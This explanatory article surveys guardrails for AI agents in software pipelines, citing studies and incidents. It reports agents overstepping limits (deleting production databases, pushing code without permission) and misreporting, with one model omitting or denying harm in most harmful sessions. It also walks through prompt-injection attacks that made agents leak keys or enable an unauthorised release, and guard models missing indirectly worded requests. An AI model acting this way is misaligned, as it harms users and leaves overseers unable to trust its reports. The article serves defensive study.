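# Guardrails for AI agents in software pipelines, and how they differ from guardrails on model outputs

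## What is an AI agent in a software pipeline, and what counts as a guardrail?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes a task. Software projects now run agents inside their pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and release code. These agents sort bug reports, review proposed changes and sometimes write changes themselves.

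A guardrail is a check or limit that keeps a model from causing harm. The older kind screens the text that enters or leaves a model. But an agent also runs commands, uses credentials and edits a repository, and those actions need a different kind of guardrail that text checks can't replace.

### The pipeline

The examples here use GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub, because the main studies of pipeline agents examine that platform.

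A repository is a project's collection of files and their history. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A stranger can also propose a change to the code by copying the repository (the copy is a "fork"), editing the copy and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edits into the original.

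On GitHub, opening an issue or a pull request is an event, and an event can start a workflow. A workflow is a file in the repository that sets out one or more jobs, each made of steps. A step runs either a script or an "action", which is a reusable package of code. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, and GitHub's hosted service provides a fresh virtual machine for every run. GitHub lists labelling new issues as a typical use, which simple scripts can do without a language model.

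Jobs often need secrets (credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens). GitHub automatically creates one of these, a repository token, before each job begins. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on a hosted runner. It works in only one repository, where it can give a job as much access as a person with write access has. Maintainers store other secrets themselves, and according to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read one of these only if the workflow file explicitly includes it.

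The secrets available to a workflow started by a stranger's contribution depend on the event that triggers it. When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the job gets read-only permissions and no stored secrets. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that this differs for other triggers, including those for new issues and comments, which strangers can also write. A second pull request trigger, `pull_request_target`, makes secrets available even when the request comes from a fork. A project that wants an agent to review outsiders' code automatically has a reason to choose this trigger, because the agent needs a key to call its model.

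### One pass of the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic describes its own coding agent this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one pass in detail for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of which files and network addresses are open to it, any standing instructions from the user or project, and finally the task.
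2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A typical request is to run a shell command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now has the result in front of it, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

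Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. On the first pass, the model asks to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth, it writes that it has fixed the bug. As Bolin notes, the main output of a coding agent is often the code it writes or edits. Here, that is the edit from the third pass, though someone used to chatbots would call the final message the output.

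A guardrail can stop a tool call before it runs, because the call is only a request until the harness carries it out. If the harness refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a blocked call doesn't necessarily end the run.

The loop also puts the maintainers' instructions, a stranger's bug report and the output of a command into the same prompt. Codex attaches a role to each message to show how much weight it should get, but the ranking only works if the model follows it.

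### How common these agents are

An agentic workflow is a pipeline workflow in which an agent carries out at least one step. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent count in *GitInject*, a study of attacks on such workflows. In September 2026 they searched GitHub for workflow files that refer to the three big vendors' agents and found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini. These are counts of files, not repositories, and they don't show how often the workflows run.

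Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories by looking for any that used one of about a thousand AI-related actions. They call all of these workflows agentic, but by their own classification only 160 of 1,033 actions ran an agent, while 572 made simpler use of a language model and 301 used no language model. The *GitInject* count is therefore the safer guide to the use of actual agents.

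Adoption figures for coding agents in general are much higher. Robbes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them. By June, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found them "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects. Both studies include agents that developers run on their own computers, so neither gives a rate for pipelines alone.

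### A repository with an agent

The running example is an agent that does two tasks in a public repository. When someone opens an issue, the agent reads it and applies labels such as "bug" or "documentation". When someone opens a pull request, the agent reviews the change and posts comments. Many of the people who open issues and pull requests are strangers to the maintainers.

One of Wang and colleagues' cases is a real workflow like this, from the repository of OpenAI's Codex. One job puts the title and body of each new issue into the prompt of an agent, which suggests suitable labels. A second job, an ordinary script, reads the agent's answer and applies the labels. In the running example, a single agent does everything on one runner, which is a simpler but more exposed design.

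- **It reads** issue titles, descriptions and comments, the code in each pull request, the files of the repository, and the output of its own commands. The files include those with names like `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, in which projects keep standing instructions for agents.
- **It holds** an API key for the model, which the project pays for, and a repository token.
- **It can change** labels and comments, which everyone can see, and any file on the runner that its shell commands can reach. If the maintainers left the token's permissions broad, it can also change the code and the releases. Unless something blocks the network, its commands can send data to outside addresses too.

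The maintainers in the example had to loosen some defaults. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the current guide to running Claude Code in a pipeline, describes an agent that by default does not start when the person who opened the issue or pull request lacks write access. Given a plain-text prompt, it also has no shell until the workflow grants one. The maintainers exempted outsiders from the write-access check, granted the shell, and chose the trigger that makes secrets available to pull requests from forks. These choices are understandable, because a project that wants outsiders' contributions handled without waiting for a human has to let outsiders start the agent somehow. Many tools have no such check to switch off. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 offered explicit control over who could invoke them.

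Prompt injection is a security attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, to redirect it from its task. In the example, the instructions could be a paragraph in a bug report addressed to the agent and not to the maintainers. For this reason, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, advises developers in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to treat issues, pull requests, comments and even README files as untrusted input.

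The other idea is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. It is much older than language models. GitHub recommends it for the repository token, and OWASP applies it to review bots, which it says should have neither deployment keys nor write access to secrets. An agent that only labels issues needs permission to edit issues, but not access to a shell.

### Where a guardrail can sit

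The loop and the pipeline around it offer five places for a guardrail.

| Place | In the running example | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|
| Text going in | A check reads a new issue before the model does | Content filter |
| Text coming out | A check reads a review comment for abusive language or a leaked key | Content filter |
| A proposed tool call | The harness compares a shell command with a list of permitted ones | Action control |
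| Around the runner | The runner blocks connections to unknown addresses | Action control |
| The final change to the repository | A separate job verifies that a label is on the approved list, then applies it | Action control |

A content filter judges text and allows, blocks, flags or edits it. An action control limits or judges what the agent does, regardless of what its text says. Some action controls are fixed rules that do not rely on a model's judgement, such as a permission or a list of approved commands. Others are action classifiers, models that judge a proposed tool call before it runs. The usual control around the runner is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. At the last place in the table, the agent can make a staged write, in which it proposes a change and a separate step with its own permissions checks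 and applies it.

Classifying a guardrail requires knowing what it tests for as well as where it sits, because a tool call is itself text and a content filter can read it. Microsoft sells a system whose guardrails can scan user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, though the two tool points are still in preview and available only for agents. Customers can select risks such as hate, violence and personal information. A filter that scans a shell command for violent language sits where an action control would, but it still checks the command's wording.

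Vendors use the word "guardrail" for different things. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, guardrails are automatic checks on input, output or tool behaviour, while a pause for human approval is a separate mechanism. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains the security design of the company's product for agentic workflows. Its answer to "how do you put guardrails on agents" is mostly architecture: an isolated container, no secrets the agent can access, staged writes, and logs of everything. Bolin uses the word for limits that outside tools must enforce themselves, because the Codex sandbox covers only the shell that Codex provides.

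Researchers tend to define guardrails more narrowly. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, defines them as screens on model inputs and outputs, though its list of examples includes systems that evaluate an agent's actions. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) makes a firmer distinction, assigning content guardrails to one layer and control over execution to another, and calls the two "complementary, not competing". That division is more useful for a pipeline, because "guardrails" on a product page could mean a filter for rude comments or a locked-down machine, and the filter gives little protection to a maintainer who needs the locked-down machine.

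### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Any check that separates dangerous items from harmless ones can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks.

The two rates are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. Suppose the agent in the example proposes 1,000 tool calls in a month, of which 10 are dangerous (the numbers are invented). An action classifier with a false-negative rate of 20% blocks eight of the dangerous calls and lets two run. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also blocks about ten of the 990 harmless calls. So more than half of the roughly 18 blocked calls are harmless, even though the classifier lets 99% of harmless calls through. If the maintainers respond by making it more lenient, it will block fewer harmless calls but let more dangerous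 ones run.

Fixed rules also make both kinds of error. A rule that blocks all network access will block harmless downloads, and a rule that permits a command will permit it even when running it is a mistake. These errors are at least predictable, because the same rule always gives the same result for the same call.

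## What can go wrong when an agent works in a pipeline?

An agent in a pipeline can do harm because an attacker steers it or because an ordinary task goes wrong. A guardrail that works in one case can be useless in the other, so each entry in this list indicates whether the threat requires an attacker. The examples use the agent that labels issues and reviews pull requests.

1. Someone asks for harmful content. A stranger opens an issue asking the agent to write malware. This needs a person with bad intentions, though not a clever one, since the request is in plain view.
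2. An outsider's text redirects the agent. This is prompt injection. It needs an attacker, who may need nothing more than a GitHub account.
3. The harness loads a file from an outside contribution as trusted instructions. A pull request can add or edit a file such as `AGENTS.md`. If the harness runs in the contributor's copy of the code, the stranger's text gets the same standing as the maintainers' own instructions. This needs an attacker. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists a worse variant among recent incidents: a flaw in a popular coding agent let a repository plant configuration that ran when the agent opened it, whatever the model made of it.
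4. Secrets or private code leak. Attackers often want exactly this, but it can happen without one. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, describe coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts.
5. The agent destroys or changes something nobody asked it to touch. This needs no attacker. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reported cases, includes a Gemini coding agent that pushed code straight to a production repository, although its instructions forbade pushing without the user's permission.
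6. Someone talks an automated reviewer into missing a flaw. A contributor adds a note claiming that a maintainer has already approved the risky part. This needs an attacker, though a reviewer can also miss a flaw unaided.
7. A dependency, plugin or tool is itself malicious. This needs an attacker, but one who may never contact the project. The attacker tampers with something the project installs.
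8. The agent writes insecure code. This needs no attacker, though one can take advantage of it. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers can study which packages a given model tends to choose, then exploit known flaws in those packages or poison them.
9. Outsiders run up the model bill. Each issue that starts the agent costs the project money. An attacker can open issues in bulk, but a burst of sincere bug reports has the same effect.

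One event can involve several of these. A stolen key, for example, is usually the result of an injection or a malicious plugin.

### How much of the harm involves an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 199 publicly reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's own action caused harm or helped an attacker. Of these, 72 did harm in the wild, and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. The rest came from vendors' tests and threat reports.

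Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases of harm in the wild. Of those 72 cases, 62 involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, and the most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target and powerful permissions that nothing checked.

These figures cover agents of every kind, and coding agents make up only a third of the 199. They also depend on what people choose to report, and some failures are less likely to be reported because the victim may never notice them, as with a stolen key, whereas a deleted database is hard to hide from customers. Still, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different data, 547 confirmed failures of coding agents in GitHub issue trackers. The most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks, not through misuse.

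Wang, Alam and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five recent models on them. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. They did so in at most 1% of control sessions, which were the same except that they lacked the hazard the report blamed. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, could run only part of the set and caused harm in 12% of those sessions.

All five models did harm more often in sessions without an attacker than in sessions with injected or other untrusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker and in none of the 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 29% and 28%.

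So guarding only against injection does not address most of the harm on record. But a public pipeline is unusually exposed to injection, because anyone can submit text to it and try again if the first attempt fails.

### Two ways for an outsider's text to take effect

Wang, Hou and colleagues, whose survey of AI-related actions supplied some of the adoption figures, then searched for workflows that outsiders could exploit. The flaw, which they call agentic workflow injection, takes two forms. Both arise when a workflow puts text that an outsider controls, such as an issue title, into a model's prompt, where it can change what the workflow does.

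In "prompt-to-agent" injection, injected text reaches an agent that has tools. If the agent treats the text as instructions, it acts on them with whatever permissions the job has. In "prompt-to-script" injection, the injected text shapes the model's answer, which a later script uses. The model needs no tools, because the script performs the harmful action.

The labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository uses an agent to suggest labels and a script to apply them. This split limits what a hijacked agent can do, but only if the script checks everything it receives. In Google's official example of a similar workflow, the script checked the labels but not the issue number that came with them, so an attacker could plant an issue that caused the workflow to relabel somebody else's issue or pull request. Google has fixed the example, which more than 100 other workflows had adopted in the same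 or a similar form.

A GitHub template for summarising new issues pasted the model's answer directly into a shell command, where part of the answer could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but projects that had copied the old version kept the flaw.

In the first of the study's two stages, a language model read the documentation and settings of 1,033 actions. It recorded whether each one ran an agent, which inputs entered a prompt, which outputs later steps could use, and whether the action could restrict who started it. Two authors checked 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. There were 453 actions with a configurable prompt and 371 that passed model output to later steps, but only 21 with explicit control over who could call them.

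In the second stage, a purpose-built scanner called TaintAWI marks every value in a workflow that an outsider can control and follows it from step to step. Once marked text enters a prompt, the scanner marks the model's output too, because the text may have influenced it. If a marked value reaches an agent's prompt or a script that changes something, the scanner has found a path. It then discards any path that a guard blocks, such as a check on the author's permissions. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as a guard, because the same model reads both that sentence and the attack.

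| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 13,392 |
| With a path from an outsider's text to an agent or a script | 881 |
| Reported, because no effective guard closed the path | 519 |
| Confirmed as exploitable | 496 |
| Previously unknown | 343 |

"Confirmed" means that the authors read all 519 reports and judged 496 exploitable under their own threat model, which assumes an attacker who can open issues, submit pull requests or comment, but cannot edit workflow files or settings. They did not attack the live workflows, so 496 is a count of open paths and doesn't show that a particular model would follow injected text. They note that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs.

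The maintainers' replies provide some outside evidence for the count, but they cover little of it. The authors prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories with some sign of use, but could formally report only 85 because the other 102 had no private channel for security reports. They received 26 replies, and in 24 of these the maintainers accepted the problem or fixed it. The scanner also missed 13 real flaws, which the authors found by reviewing 400 alerts that only other tools had raised.

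Most of the 496 cases do not involve an agent in the strict sense. The prompt-to-script pattern appears in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103, with 26 showing both. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which makes a plain call to a model, accounts for 393 cases, about half of the 795 workflows in the sample that use it. Anthropic's Claude Code action appears in 5,212 workflows but in only 13 confirmed cases.

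The difference probably arises because Claude Code's action, by default, does not start for people without write access, while `ai-inference` has no such check. Few maintainers add their own checks. Of the 362 workflows with an effective guard, 306 relied entirely on controls built into the action.

The most common entry point was an issue's title or description, which accounted for 429 of the confirmed cases. In 391 cases, the injected text could lead to a change on GitHub, such as a label, a comment or an edit, and in 307 to a shell command or another tool call.

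### Demonstrations and real attempts

In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes how the security company Aikido tested a private copy of the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI, using test credentials. An issue containing injected instructions made the agent publish its own keys in the text of an issue. The agent could run only four kinds of command, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. These were enough to expose the keys, because anyone can read a public issue.

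Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. In *GitInject*, Isbarov and colleagues have since reproduced such attacks in live pipelines.

Daelman's results also cast doubt on a common remedy. Wang, Hou and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text through a restricted command. But the model still reads the text, and in Aikido's tests of Claude Code with the write-access check off, attackers could almost always extract a privileged token even when the agent had fetched the text itself.

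In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) investigated how often people try prompt injection outside a laboratory. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display to human readers but that an agent receives. Most of what they found was harmless, such as notes that projects leave for their own agents. They identified 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items.

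Nineteen of the attacks were attempts to steal secrets (threat 4). Another 16 were attempts to make the agent do work for the attacker, and 11 of those came from one account whose owner wanted agents to star its repositories. The remaining eight were attempts to forge an agent's verdict (threat 6 when the agent reviews code). In one of these, the attacker told an issue classifier that a review had already taken place.

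Attacks were rare, but more than half of them addressed a specific agent that the project ran, most often the one that sorted issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the workflow file first. A maintainer of a public repository has to assume that attackers can also read its guardrails, at least those in the workflow file.

These are attempts, not successes. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Some may also be security research, since six sent their results to services that researchers favour. On the other hand, the search covered only hidden text, so it excluded injections in an issue's visible title, where the best-known real attack began.

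### An unauthorised release: Cline, February 2026

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude Code sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), they let any GitHub user start the workflow and gave Claude Code a shell, as the maintainers in the running example did. They did limit the workflow's repository token, which could read the code and write to issues but not push changes.

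The weak point was a cache that the issue workflow shared with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. GitHub uses caches to keep files between runs and save time. Anyone who could run code in the issue workflow could plant files in the cache for the release workflow to pick up, and the release workflow held the publishing credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. By his account in *Clinejection* (2026), Cline fixed it only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the workflow 30 minutes later. Cline also replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

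On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed a separate agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

The damage was small, mostly by luck. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no stolen user data and no changes to its source code or editor extensions. But Cline lost control of a release channel, and the intruder could have used it to send those users something much more harmful.

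Cline explains how an injection could expose the token, but not who took it. Khan thought the issue workflow was the most obvious way in, but wasn't certain. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) provides the missing evidence, a deleted issue from late January whose title contained an injection copied from Khan's test repository. He recovered the issue from a public archive and thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point. Even so, unlike Aikido's test, this was an attack on a live project without its consent.

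The permission that mattered most was the agent's shell access, in a workflow that any stranger could start. Cline calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Limiting the repository token was sensible, but it could not protect another job's credential.

### A deletion without an attacker: PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A single call to PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, deleted both the database and the backups stored at the same level. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it took nine seconds.

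The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found. According to Botcrawl's account of Crane's post, PocketOS had created the token for routine work on custom domains and did not realise that it could also delete data.

Rental businesses had to handle pickups and payments without their records. The short news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company eventually got the data back. It also urges caution about the agent's own explanation of events.

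Crane published that explanation, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The token's permissions are firmer evidence of what went wrong, because agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable. In the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of the company SaaStr, although the user had ordered a freeze on changes. According to the report of the incident, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. The agent was not running in a pipeline, but a pipeline's most ordinary tasks can have the same result.

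In the reconstruction, the agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests to check the fix, and the tests wipe the live data. The five models wiped the data this way in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the live data stayed intact in all 15 sessions. Two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, did better and asked for permission because of the freeze, but each was run only three times. Almost any list of approved commands for a pipeline would include running the tests.

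### A tampered plugin channel: Plugin4Shell, September 2026

Plugins give an agent extra tools or instructions, and users install them from marketplaces. A marketplace can guard against later tampering by reviewing a plugin and "pinning" it, which means recording the exact version it reviewed. The agent should then install only that version.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These tools requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code without the user clicking on anything, and the installation would still look correct.

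Constantin (2026) explains in the news report *Plugin4Shell* that the remedy is a single check after the download. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes. Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

Plugin4Shell is a demonstration, and AIR names no victims. The company also sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected. The permission at fault, which plugins get by default, lets them reach whatever the person running the agent can reach. In a pipeline, they could reach whatever the job can reach, including its secrets.

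Real attackers have used simpler methods. According to *aiAuthZ*, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that agents could use as a tool, put out 15 clean releases before adding code that sent users' email elsewhere. A review at installation would have found nothing. Red Hat (2026) points out that a tool on a remote server is even harder to review, because its owner can change what it returns without touching the project's repository.

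Pillar Security describes another real case, in which an attacker stole marketplace credentials from a compromised pipeline at Trivy, a security scanner, and published a malicious extension for the editor VS Code. The extension started developers' own coding agents with the widest permissions available and prompted them to collect keys and passwords.

Models seem to be worse at resisting malicious or altered components than ordinary prompt injection. When Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated incidents involving such components, the five models did harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, compared with 0% to 28% for untrusted instructions. An instruction to install something looks out of place in a bug report but normal in the setup guide of a plugin the user has just asked for.

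## What do guardrails on model outputs check, and how well do they work?

Developers built most content filters to guard against people who ask a model for something harmful. They later built others to detect injected instructions and leaked keys. All of these filters are somewhat useful in a pipeline whose agent posts on a public page.

### The parts of a filter

A content filter needs a written list of what counts as harmful, a model that scores text against the list, and an action to take when text scores above a set threshold.

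Anthropic has published the four categories used by the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Writing ransomware is "prohibited use". Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", because both security testers and criminals do it. Scanning public systems is "low-risk dual use", and debugging is "benign use". The filters are meant to block everything in the first two categories and nothing in the last. By design, they also block a large fraction of the low-risk category.

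The scoring model can be a general language model with the list in its prompt, or a model trained for the job. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for finance, medicine and law. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them, and turned the articles into harmless requests. They also added real conversations and older datasets. Three language models from different companies then sorted every item into one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful", and the researchers kept only the items that at least two models put in the same category. That left 56,653 training examples, about a third of them from the three specialist fields.

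In one of their examples, a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a haircut, in finance, is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk.

The scoring model typically returns a number, and the system responds if the number is above the threshold. The most familiar response is blocking, but a system can also remove the offending part, show a warning, queue the text for a person to review, or pass the request to a less capable model, as with Fable 5.

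### Choosing a threshold

Suppose people and the agent post 10,000 comments in the example repository over a year, and 20 of them are abusive. A filter gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented.

| Block if the score is above | Abusive comments blocked | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
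| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 499 | 96% |

The filter is equally good in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the false-negative rate from 50% to 5% but raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5%. The figures in the last column are so poor because harmless comments outnumber abusive ones by about 500 to one. If only two comments in 10,000 were abusive, the middle threshold would still block about 100 harmless ones.

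Hidden prompt injections are much rarer than that, at about one in every 3.3 million items in Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub. At that rate, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack among the items it checked. A project that attackers target will see more attacks than average, but most alarms would still be false unless its attack rate were thousands of times higher than average.

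Published scores often hide the trade-off between catching harmful items and flagging safe ones. Many developers report F1, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a filter with 14 harm categories, which its developers compared with other models. The filter and a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. The developers then set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. At that setting, their filter caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

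Models differ widely in how often they flag harmless content and how often they miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, older, general-purpose models. The more recent gpt-5.4-mini did better, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones. Four models built for filtering raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items of kinds their documentation didn't cover.

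Anthropic set the thresholds for Fable 5 knowing that they would block harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic had already made the margin larger than for any earlier model when Amazon researchers reported a way around it. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Agents in pipelines mostly code and debug, so maintainers who use the model will also have more harmless requests flagged.

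Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an even stricter biology filter, which blocked almost all biology questions. When a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the filter switched him to a weaker model, according to the newsletter's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

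Retraining can therefore reduce one kind of error without a matching rise in the other, which moving a threshold can't do. It isn't a permanent fix, though. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. It still let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which an agent that reviews pull requests may well need to do.

### Guard models and refusal training

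A guard model is a language model trained to sort text into harm categories. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard (2023) with starting the approach. Meta built it by further training a general-purpose model to classify both prompts and responses under a list of categories that users could adapt.

Among the later guard models, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe and covers 119 languages and dialects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons over a written policy, so a user can change the policy without retraining the model.

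These models differ more in their false alarms than in the harm they catch. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new chip for running language models, compares the developers' own guard models with four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. The developers' larger model came within one point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version on F1, but it flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. Rates like these would be unworkable in a busy repository, although test sets usually contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

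With refusal training, developers build a similar judgement into the main model by training it to decline harmful requests. There is no separate filter, and customers have no threshold to adjust. If a stranger opens an issue asking the example agent to write malware, refusal training is the first safeguard.

Guard models and refusal training both depend on harm being recognizable from the text. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this assumption independently of the guard models' makers. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways (indirect, direct and blunt) without changing what it asked for. Karne then sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

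Karne then ran four guard models on the same requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.

| Guard model | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, among those Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

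The last column matters most, because a guardrail adds no protection when it catches a request that the model would have refused anyway. Llama Guard 3 looks nearly useless in that column, despite looking excellent in the first.

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were indirect. Answering would be right if the indirect versions were simply milder, so Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 86% of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

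More filtering of the same kind helped little. When Karne loosened the thresholds to allow 10% false positives, the guards still let through more than a third of those 344 requests. With false positives held to the same 1%, the best single guard missed 153 of the requests, and all seven monitors combined, including three that read the model's internal state, missed 184.

This seems to happen because the guards and the model both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. When Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activations along the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, the share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Training can correct some of this. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, it caught 89% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%.

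Karne's test uses requests for harmful content, where the evidence of harm is in the text itself. Guard models do worse on agents' tool calls. In one set of injection-attack logs that Mou and colleagues used, Qwen3Guard caught under 2% of the unsafe calls.

### Classifiers for dangerous knowledge

Some filters protect a deployed model from a much narrower threat. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

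The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model generates example conversations from it. The developers then translate these, rephrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, and use the resulting conversations to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can cut the answer off midway.

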